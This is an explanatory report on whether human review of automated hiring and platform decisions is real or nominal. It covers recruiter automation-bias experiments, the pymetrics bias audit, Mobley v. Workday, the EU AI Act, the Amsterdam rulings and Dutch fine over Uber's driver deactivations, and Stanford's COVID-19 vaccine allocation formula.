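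Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, a "bad AI" that was right about 75% of the time, a "good AI" that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the right answer. He told recruiters how accurate their AI was and gave them 12 practice applications. The table shows estimates from his results for the remaining 32 applications.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of recruiters | Time per application |
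|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Bad | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Good | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the good AI followed its advice more often than those with the bad AI, and spent about a third less time on each application. Dell'Acqua describes them as falling asleep at the wheel. But recruiters with the good AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the bad AI may instead have made people work harder. How often recruiters clicked to see more of an application hardly differed.

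The evidence that the good AI led to worse decisions is also thin. The one-point difference in accuracy between recruiters with the good and bad AI could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the bad AI did better on a ten-point scale that also took account of their confidence, but that result was only borderline significant.

Dell'Acqua's explanation is a model in which a recruiter gains 1 from a correct decision and can guarantee one by spending effort that costs C. If the software's output leaves the recruiter thinking that an applicant is suitable with probability P, checking is worthwhile only when

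C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.2. At a P of 0.7, deciding without checking carries a 30% risk of a mistake, which is higher than C, so the recruiter checks. At 0.9 the risk is 10%, so the recruiter accepts the recommendation. Better software produces more probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer applicants. This is sensible for the recruiter, but the employer bears the consequences of the mistakes that go unchecked.

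In the model, this can make a recruiter with fairly good software less accurate than one with useless software, because checking always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that he assumed this for simplicity. Real checking is less reliable, and recruiters working alone in the experiment were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### The cost of trusting software too little

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. Recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed the good AI, but they intervened often enough to reduce that to 74%. Collins thinks employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

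The recruiters with the perfect AI are even better evidence for that view. Dell'Acqua had told them that its recommendations were right more than 99% of the time, but they still made the wrong decision for about 15% of applicants. More experienced recruiters did worse with the perfect AI than less experienced ones, apparently because they relied more on their own judgment.

Recruiters who overrule ranking software can easily lower accuracy even while catching some of its mistakes. Suppose the software is right about 85 of 100 applicants. A recruiter who corrects seven of its 15 mistakes but also overrules 18 correct recommendations ends up with 26 mistakes, or 74% accuracy. To improve on the software, the recruiter has to be right more than half the time when overruling it.

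As with retail managers, that depends on what the recruiter knows beyond the software's data. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew almost nothing more, because they couldn't phone an applicant or ask a colleague what the job really involved. Collins' argument is therefore strongest when the recruiter and the software have only the same CV to work from.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms whose managers could meet applicants for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could hire against the ratings. Turnover was a serious problem because the median worker left after 99 days and the first weeks were paid training.

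Workers stayed about 26% longer when firms hired them with the test than without it. To find out whether managers improved on the ratings, the researchers counted how often each manager hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better colour. They divided this count by the highest number possible for that group of applicants:

exception rate = times a hired applicant outranked by an unhired one ÷ maximum possible

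Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and a manager hires four greens and one yellow. The manager passed over six greens to hire that yellow, which counts as six exceptions. Hiring five yellows and no greens would give the maximum of 50 exceptions, so the exception rate here is 12%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 to 7% shorter employment. The test lengthened employment by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, compared with about 9% at locations one standard deviation above average.

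The firms did not randomly decide which managers could overrule the test, so other differences between managers might explain some of this. The researchers also couldn't see job offers. If all the green applicants turned a job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have ignored the test.

But other results also suggest that many exceptions were mistakes. Sometimes a manager hired a red applicant first and a green or yellow one from the same pool in a later month. Those green and yellow applicants stayed 12 to 14% longer than the red ones. The researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter employment in return for faster workers, though only a quarter of hires had data on output per hour.

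Some of the exceptions may have been good despite the average loss, as with the car-parts merchants' overrides. The managers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. A shift lead who hires someone and then works beside them for a year might do better. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback on their hires as an alternative to restricting their discretion, and caution that managers' judgment may be more valuable in hiring for complex jobs.

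Deferring too much to the ranking software does the most harm when it is biased or misses something the recruiter could find out, and deferring too little does when the software is accurate and the recruiter has only a hunch.

### When software interviews and a recruiter decides

Software can also collect information for recruiters without recommending anyone. In a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters then evaluated the interview and a standardised test and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

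Applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer, although professional recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would lead to worse results. ERE reports that more of them also started work and that retention rose, so recruiters do not seem to have filled jobs with people who quickly left. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that applicants found the AI less natural. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as those led by people, but they saved time by not conducting the interviews themselves. For example, a recruiter who normally interviews for 15 minutes and reviews for five would now spend only ten minutes reviewing, half the total time.

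The longer reviews may even have helped, if recruiters were thinking about what applicants had said. The experiment doesn't show this directly, but it does show that recruiters can do more than approve a ranking when part of hiring is automated. That could change if the employer added an AI score at the top of each interview. Recruiters might then read the score first and skim the rest, like the participants who copied biased recommendations.

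### Four million applications and one vendor

A recruiter who reads every application carefully can still miss problems that are visible only across many jobs. Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and two other US universities examined about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted between 2018 and 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used the same vendor, pymetrics.

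Pymetrics scored applicants on online games rather than CVs. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of processing information. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Pymetrics recommended about 58% of applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest.

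US regulators look for discrimination by comparing how often an employer selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the second rate to the first was 0.90, which looks acceptable. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant.

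Analyzing each position separately gave different results. Nearly 11% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were about 5% of positions and 15% of applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

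To see how pooling hides this, suppose a vendor screens applicants for ten jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 White applicants. For nine jobs, it recommends 60% of both groups. For the tenth, it recommends 60% of White applicants but only 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.5. Across all ten jobs, it recommends 60% of White applicants and 57% of Black applicants, so the pooled ratio is 0.95.

The recruiter for the tenth job might not notice either. The recruiter would expect fair software to list 60 White and 30 Black applicants if twice as many White people as Black people had applied. To find the problem, the recruiter needs to know who was on the list before the software shortened it.

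New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different positions and employers. They recommend measuring each position separately.

Recruiters also cannot see when other employers have rejected the same person. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. For four applications, the figure would be about 3% if each had an independent 42% chance of failing. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but rejections still clustered more than chance would predict when the researchers accounted for this in their own baseline.

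Part of the reason is that pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly in March could still be losing jobs because of it in December. Some employers also shared a model, so an applicant who failed at one was bound to fail at the other. By contrast, in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, the firms' rejections were roughly independent of each other.

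The rejected applicants could have been recommended for other jobs. When the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant was recommended by at least 52. But applicants don't know which jobs those are. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that an applicant would have to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

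The study has important gaps. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Some people may have failed repeatedly because they kept applying for work that didn't suit them. A low impact ratio can prompt an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The results also may not apply to software that ranks CVs, especially newer systems based on language models. Still, if several employers use the same language model to read CVs, it is easy to see how similar clustering could occur.

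### Mobley v. Workday: employer or vendor?

When software rejects an applicant unfairly, the employer can blame the software's vendor, and the vendor can reply that the employer makes the hiring decisions. If both defences succeeded, nobody would be held responsible for a rejection that no person had considered.

A US court is examining this problem in Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

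Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's claims to proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given it their traditional task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025, she provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim.

Workday tried again to have claims dismissed and failed in June 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that a judge called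 this argument "odd" because it might expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries.

These rulings let the case continue and do not decide whether Workday's software discriminated. But the agent theory sensibly addresses the problem of each side blaming the other, because it can make a vendor liable without excusing the employer. Both can influence the result. At pymetrics, for instance, the vendor designed the games and trained the models, while the employer chose which of its staff the models should treat as examples of success. An employer that picked 50 similar people could get a biased model even if the vendor was careful.

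A recruiter who never saw Mobley's application could truthfully say that they didn't reject it, and might not know whether it was rejected because of a knock-out question or a low score. The vendor and the employer's head office are more likely to have records of the reason.

US law on hiring discrimination may also change. Under the theory of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order put this theory under scrutiny, and they say it is unclear what the order will mean for employment law.

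### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires employers that use the software to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Data protection law separately limits fully automated decisions, which matters more in the cases over Uber's account deactivations.

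The Act, passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, which is the date Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties for uses such as hiring to as late as 2 December 2027, so employers may not have to comply by the original date.

Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that the duty to stay aware of automation bias will be hard to fulfil. Participants who thought the AI's advice was poor still followed it, so training that warns recruiters about bias may not be enough. An employer could instead have recruiters record their own view of an applicant before they see the software's, which would at least show how often the software changes their minds.

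The power to reverse a recommendation also does little for applicants the recruiter never sees. The Act doesn't specify how many applications a person must read, and reading all 2,404 would defeat the purpose of the software. But a recruiter with time for 60 could read the top 50 and ten chosen at random from the rest, without knowing which were which. Each low-ranked application would have about a 0.4% chance of being read, but across 100 vacancies recruiters would read 1,000 of them, and the employer could see how many deserved an interview.

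## Uber's account deactivations: when human review is only nominal

Uber drivers have no supervisor in the usual sense. An app offers them trips, passengers rate them, and software looks for signs of fraud or poor service. If it finds any, Uber may deactivate the driver's account temporarily or permanently, which stops the driver from earning through Uber.

Uber says that people review its decisions to deactivate accounts. Drivers who lost theirs disputed this in court, because EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. Judges in Amsterdam therefore had to decide when a person's review is real rather than nominal. The same question arises when a recruiter reads 60 of 2,404 applications.

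### From a fraud signal to a closed account

In the cases that reached the Amsterdam courts, a program called ERAF first applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. After it flagged a driver, two employees of Uber's operational risk team decided whether to close the account. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's internal rules required these employees to examine facts besides the software's findings.

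The table follows a fraud case through each step. The last row describes Uber's current policy.

| Step | Who acts | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud signal | Software | Data such as routes, devices and documents |
| Temporary block | Software | The same data |
| Review | Two employees in Krakow, Poland | The software's findings and other records, but in three of the four court cases no explanation from the driver |
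| Message | Uber informs the driver | The driver sees an accusation of fraud, often without details |
| Appeal | An employee | The case file and any evidence the driver sends |

Suppose a driver takes a nine-kilometre route for a six-kilometre trip because police have closed a bridge. The software detects a detour that raised the fare. A reviewer can see the route on a map and check the driver's history for similar detours, but neither the map nor the history shows that the bridge was closed. The driver could explain the closure in one sentence. A careful reviewer might also notice that every other driver avoided the bridge that evening, if the reviewer has access to their trips and time to look.

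Drivers with low customer ratings had less protection. The Dutch data protection authority found that software could close their accounts permanently without any review, which Uber denies.

Uber may suspend drivers suspected of fraud and inform them only afterwards, according to *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a presentation the company gave to officials in Minnesota. The presentation's examples of fraud include altered documents and several devices online at once under the same account.

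Uber now promises that there will "always be a manual human review" and lets drivers send audio or video recordings. These general rules appear on the same page as its *Maryland Driver Deactivation Policy*. Drivers can request a review of a decision that removes access for more than seven days, except in the most serious cases. A driver whom Uber blocks for six days could therefore lose most of a week's income with no right to a review under that rule. Uber says that a real person evaluates every appeal.

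Job adverts give some idea of who the reviewers are. Uber's *Risk and Compliance Specialist* advertises a job in Krakow that is 90% case-by-case account review. Six months' experience of investigating fraud or compliance is "a big plus" but apparently not required. The advert asks for good English but no other language, although the team works with coordinators across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The Muse's *Risk and Compliance Specialist*, an advert for a similar job in the same office, also includes appeals in the duties, so some drivers may be appealing to close colleagues of the people who deactivated them.

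Reaching a person can also be difficult. Fairwork (2026), a project that rates working conditions on platforms, found no evidence that Uber workers in Poland had access to human support within a reasonable time. It found an effective appeals process at three other platforms, including the delivery firm Glovo. Platforms can therefore document a working process, though the lack of evidence for Uber doesn't prove that its support was slow.

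### What Article 22 of the GDPR forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing an account clearly has such effects, because it ends a contract or cuts off income.

*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains the main exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if the person has consented or if automation is necessary for a contract between them. Even then, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 separately entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

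The legal dispute therefore centres on the word "solely". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises European guidance as requiring that human involvement be more than symbolic and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. Without this requirement, a company could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone just to click "confirm".

### Three rulings in Amsterdam

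On 11 March 2021, the district court first accepted Uber's description of its human review, in a case brought by four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that Uber closed an account only if two members of the risk team agreed, and the court concluded that these decisions were not automated. It still ordered Uber to give two of the drivers the personal data behind its decisions, because Uber hadn't told them what they had supposedly done.

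The court had not tested how the review worked. Gellert and colleagues explain that under Dutch civil procedure a statement counts as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its team.

In the next ruling to attract attention, the court instead found that Uber had deactivated drivers by purely automated means, and it annulled the decisions. It gave Uber a week to restore the accounts and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The blog dates the ruling to 14 April 2021, but lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) date it to 24 February. If the slides are right, the ruling came before the March judgment and only became widely known later.

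This ruling didn't test the review process either, because Uber never took part. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the case concerned five British drivers and one Dutch driver. Uber said it had been unaware of the case and called the default judgment "automatic and not considered". It planned to contest the ruling, and had told ITV that a person examined the algorithm's decision before every deactivation (UNLEASH (2021)). Within a few weeks, the district court reached opposite conclusions about Uber's deactivations, each time on facts the losing side hadn't disputed.

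The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the March case and, on 4 April 2023, ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber said its risk team in Krakow had investigated each fraud signal by hand, but the court found no proof that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that supported the drivers, quotes this passage.

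The court based its decision on gaps in the evidence. Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had, how much they knew or how they influenced the decisions. There was also no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the reviewers talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

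The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court thought made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. All four cases involved the same company and the same type of accusation, so the interview seems to have made the difference. An interview is reasonable evidence of a real review, since a driver can tell the reviewer about a closed bridge, for example. It is not conclusive, because the interviewer can listen and then approve whatever the software recommended.

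The court found that Uber had failed to show that its reviewers did more than blindly click "confirm", but it did not find that this was all they did. Better records might have changed the result, so a company that reviews cases properly has good reason to document how it does so.

Uber maintained that people had made the decisions. It said the court had failed to recognise its "robust processes" and that the rulings concerned a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.

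The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about its fraud detection. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) links this order to two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK.

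The appeal court held that the right to an explanation of the logic under Article 15 covers only fully automated decisions. If Uber employs a competent reviewer who relies heavily on a fraud score, the driver may therefore lose the right to learn how the software produced that score. Metikoš criticises this reading and prefers that of the Austrian regulator, which granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. The regulator's reading seems better, because a driver needs to know what misled the reviewer to correct the mistake.

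### The fine of nearly €825 million

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions that no person had reviewed, even nominally. The case began in 2020, when the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

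CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority's summary, published by the European Data Protection Board as *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dates the incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about automated decisions. It says Uber has since stopped the violations.

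These findings don't contradict Uber's claim that staff in Krakow reviewed permanent deactivations for fraud. But even if the staff reviewed them carefully, drivers could have lost several days' income before the review began.

Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. Its main objections, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, were that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, instead reports that Uber said it "no longer" closed accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That wording suggests that it once did, though it may only be a loose paraphrase.

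Uber also called the fine disproportionate, arguing that few drivers were affected. It said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, who may have been far more numerous. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, is therefore misleading.

The size of the fine depends largely on Uber's turnover, which the trade publication PPC Land puts at about €44.5 billion worldwide in 2025. The fine was a little under half the legal maximum, which is 4% of that turnover, or about €1.78 billion.

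Article 22 may also apply to decisions that nobody could review one at a time. In a collective action against Uber, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* argues that the company's automated pay and trip allocation are also illegal. A person has time to investigate a deactivation, but not to check every fare in the seconds before a driver accepts a trip. For pay, supervising the system's rules would probably do more good than reviewing individual decisions.

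### How to tell whether a review is real

In 2025, the Dutch authority published draft guidance on meaningful human intervention. According to PPC Land's summary, reviewers need real power to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. The guidance and the facts missing from Uber's defence together suggest a practical test.

A reviewer, like a warehouse supervisor handling automated warnings, needs information, time and the authority to overrule the software without being penalised. For a deactivation, the information usually has to include the driver's explanation. The reviewer also needs the competence to assess it, such as knowing that GPS can wrongly place a car on a parallel street. If all this is in place and the software makes mistakes, the reviewer should sometimes reverse its decisions, so a reversal rate close to zero is a warning sign that the review may be only nominal.

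Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day, spends 90% of that time on cases (the share in Uber's advert), and gets 120 flagged drivers a day. That leaves 432 minutes, or 3.6 minutes per driver. A proper check takes 18 minutes: two to read the software's findings, six to examine the trips, and ten to contact the driver and consider the reply. The reviewer can properly check 24 drivers and has to approve the other 96 deactivations on trust.

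Suppose also that the software is wrong about one driver in ten, so 12 of the 120 are innocent. For simplicity, we assume that a proper check always reveals the truth. The table shows the average results of three ways of handling these cases.

| Method | Innocent drivers cleared | Guilty drivers cleared | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer properly checks 24 random cases and approves the rest | 2.4 | 0 | 2% |
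| One reviewer clears 12 drivers at random | 1.2 | 10.8 | 10% |
| Five reviewers properly check all 120 cases | 12 | 0 | 10% |

Even if the single reviewer in the first row is honest and skilled, nearly ten innocent drivers still lose their accounts every day. The platform needs five reviewers, or software that flags fewer innocent drivers.

The second row shows why a reversal rate alone isn't a sufficient test of human review. If a regulator demanded a rate of 10%, a lazy reviewer could meet it by clearing drivers at random, and most of the drivers cleared would be guilty. A low rate can also be correct. If the software were wrong about only one driver in a thousand, a perfect reviewer with 120 cases a day would reverse a decision about once every eight days.

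A platform could find out which explanation applies by giving 200 deactivations that reviewers approved to experienced investigators who don't know the outcome. With the single reviewer in the first row, the investigators would find about 16 innocent drivers. This audit would be much more informative than a policy promising human review, and it would have given the appeal court some of the figures it lacked.

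Uber's rule that two employees must agree on a deactivation could also help, but only if they work independently. If each wrongly judges half of the innocent drivers guilty, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about a quarter of those drivers. If the second employee copies the first, both will be wrong about half. Uber could reduce that risk by hiding the first employee's decision from the second.

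Nominal review can harm reviewers as well as drivers. If a deactivation turns out to be wrong, the platform can blame the software's mistake on the employee who approved it, even though that employee had 3.6 minutes per case. The reverse happened at Stanford, where managers blamed an algorithm for a vaccine list.

### The case for suspending first

Platforms have a good reason to act before a full review when someone may be in danger. Suppose a passenger reports at 11 pm that a driver has assaulted them, and the driver is about to pick up someone else. A reviewer can't hear both sides in the next five minutes, and waiting risks a second assault, which the platform can't undo. If it suspends the driver for the night and the report turns out to be wrong, it can repay the lost earnings, perhaps €150.

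The same argument applies to some kinds of fraud. If a driver fails an identity check, someone Uber has never vetted may be using the account. Uber's general rules therefore allow it to remove access without notice for reasons such as safety or legal compliance.

But this argument justifies only a temporary suspension, and it doesn't apply to every accusation that platforms treat as urgent. Ratings usually fall over many trips, so someone has time to read the complaints before closing an account. If the software flags a possible unnecessary detour, Uber can hold back the disputed part of the fare while a reviewer asks the driver about the route.

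Fast suspension also gives dishonest passengers more power over drivers. Uber acknowledges some customers make false complaints to get refunds, and says it tries to exclude these from its decisions. A fair system would have someone look at a serious complaint within minutes, investigate it within a day or two, and pay drivers for lost time if the investigation cleared them. Otherwise, a driver with a car loan could be in financial trouble before being cleared.

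### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. This includes emergency suspensions, so a platform that operates at night will need someone on duty who can make them.

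Article 10 also covers much of the test above. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff need the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers. Publishing reversal rates and audit results would be a sensible part of that evaluation.

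Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of a decision and to a contact person who can discuss the facts with them. If a platform restricts, suspends or terminates an account, it must give written reasons by the day this takes effect. Workers can request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise written answer. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. These protections also cover self-employed workers, though a separate EU regulation governs explanations and reviews for some who count as business users.

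The directive does less to ensure that drivers are heard before a decision. The interview that persuaded the Amsterdam court took place before Uber closed the account, whereas the directive allows the conversation with a contact person to happen afterwards. A platform might also claim that a human made a decision when someone spent five seconds approving it. Courts will probably have to decide again how much a reviewer must do.

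Member states had to write these rights into national law by 2 December 2026. Until a state has done so, drivers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company such as Uber. The European Commission can take late states to court, but that tends to be slow.

The older protection, Article 22 of the GDPR, may become weaker. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposed text would let a company rely on automation alone even if a person were available to make the decision. The directive's requirement that a human decide on account closures would then matter even more.

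### Seattle and newer US rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so app workers' rights depend on where they work. Seattle's deactivation ordinance, which took effect in January 2025, generally requires platforms to give app-based workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them, except in cases of egregious misconduct. The exception lets platforms act without that delay in the most urgent safety cases, but it doesn't let them skip the notice for every low rating.

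Uber's *Seattle Deactivation Challenge Procedure Policy* gives couriers 90 days to challenge a deactivation and submit evidence such as photos or videos. An employee reviews the case, and Uber sends a written statement with supporting evidence within 14 days, about as fast as the EU directive requires. The evidence is particularly useful because a courier who sees the disputed route can explain that a bridge was closed, instead of having to guess what led to an accusation of "fraud".

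Other states have introduced rules too. In a policy for Colorado, Uber (2026) says workers should be able to request a review and provide evidence. From 1 January 2027, Uber will apply new policies in Maryland and Virginia to comply with laws there. To uphold a deactivation in either state, it must find that a serious enough violation more likely than not occurred, given all the circumstances. It will generally decide within 15 days, but either side can request 15 more days.

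This standard of proof gives the reviewer a clearer question to answer than whether the software's suspicion seems reasonable, but it still permits many mistakes. If reviewers upheld 100 deactivations and were 60% sure of each, about 40 of those drivers would be innocent. A higher standard might be fairer for permanent deactivation, although it would return more dangerous drivers to the road. Drivers also lose income while they wait for a decision. Someone who earns $150 a day and would have worked 21 days during a 30-day appeal would lose $3,150.

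The definition of deactivation can matter more than the appeal procedure. According to Uber's Maryland policy, losing access for failing to comply with facial recognition checks does not count as a deactivation under state law. So if the software fails to recognise a driver who has shaved off his beard, he may have no right to appeal under the Maryland rules, even though a person could probably settle the matter by comparing two photographs.

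## Stanford's vaccine list: managers who blame the algorithm

In December 2020, managers at Stanford's hospital blamed an algorithm for a decision that people had made, unlike Uber, which insisted that people had made decisions that drivers blamed on software. The hospital had 5,000 places in its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. Only seven of its about 1,300 residents, who are doctors still in training, got a place, although many of them treated COVID-19 patients.

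The algorithm was a short formula, and people had chosen everything in it.

### From Tuesday's error to Friday's protest

On 17 December, a council of chief residents complained to Stanford's leaders that senior doctors who had worked from home since March were on the list. That week, the hospital had asked residents to volunteer for intensive care, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020).

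The next day, residents and other young doctors protested at the hospital as vaccinations began. Tim Morrison, who directed the ambulatory care team, told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work" (BigDATAwire, *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu*, 2020), and one protester shouted back, "Algorithms suck!"

The chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, leaders had known about the error since Tuesday and had decided not to revise the list. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to say whether leaders had known. He told the student newspaper that the lists were meant for review but "became published and interpreted as final", and that leaders began correcting them on Thursday morning (The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020)).

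After the protest, leaders wrote in an email to staff that they "should have acted more swiftly to address the errors", as quoted in NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). The email fits the residents' account slightly better, though the leaders didn't say when they learned of the errors. In both accounts, people could have stopped the list after the formula produced it.

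### What the formula counted

Each employee got a score between 0 and 3.48, and those with the highest scores came first. The score was based on age, job and guidelines from California's public health department. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* explains that employees got points for being 65 or older, or 25 or younger. They also got points based on how common COVID-19 was in their job and department, the percentage of tests that were positive, and the share of the hospital's tests that came from people in their job.

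Stanford's algorithm was a rules-based formula and did not use machine learning. The AI Incident Database describes it that way too, but lists machine learning as the technique.

The table compares two doctors, using invented points.

| | Doctor aged 68, working from home | Resident aged 29, in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.5 | 0 |
| Department's COVID-19 figures | 0.6 | 0 (no department recorded) |
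| Job's COVID-19 figures | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Public health guidelines | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The resident in the example scores zero for department because residents rotate between units, and an email from a chief resident said they had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation. Their age didn't help either, because most American doctors start their residency after 25 and finish it long before 65. Recording the department would raise the resident's score to 2.2, but the resident would overtake the older doctor only if the hospital also dropped the points for age.

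The older doctor's department points are also misleading, because they reflect the risk to people who work in the department and this doctor was at home.

### The choices behind the ranking

Someone also had to decide what the vaccine was for. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, explain that preventing deaths and preventing infections lead to different rankings, and that Stanford's formula seems to have aimed at preventing deaths. That aim is easier to defend than the protests might suggest. An employee's risk of dying is:

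risk of death = chance of infection × chance of dying if infected

Suppose the 68-year-old has a 1% chance of catching the virus before the next delivery of vaccine and, if infected, a 2% chance of dying. The resident has a 10% chance of catching it and, if infected, a 0.02% chance of dying. The older doctor's risk of death is then 0.02%, ten times the resident's 0.002%. A hospital that cared only about deaths among its staff would vaccinate the older doctor first.

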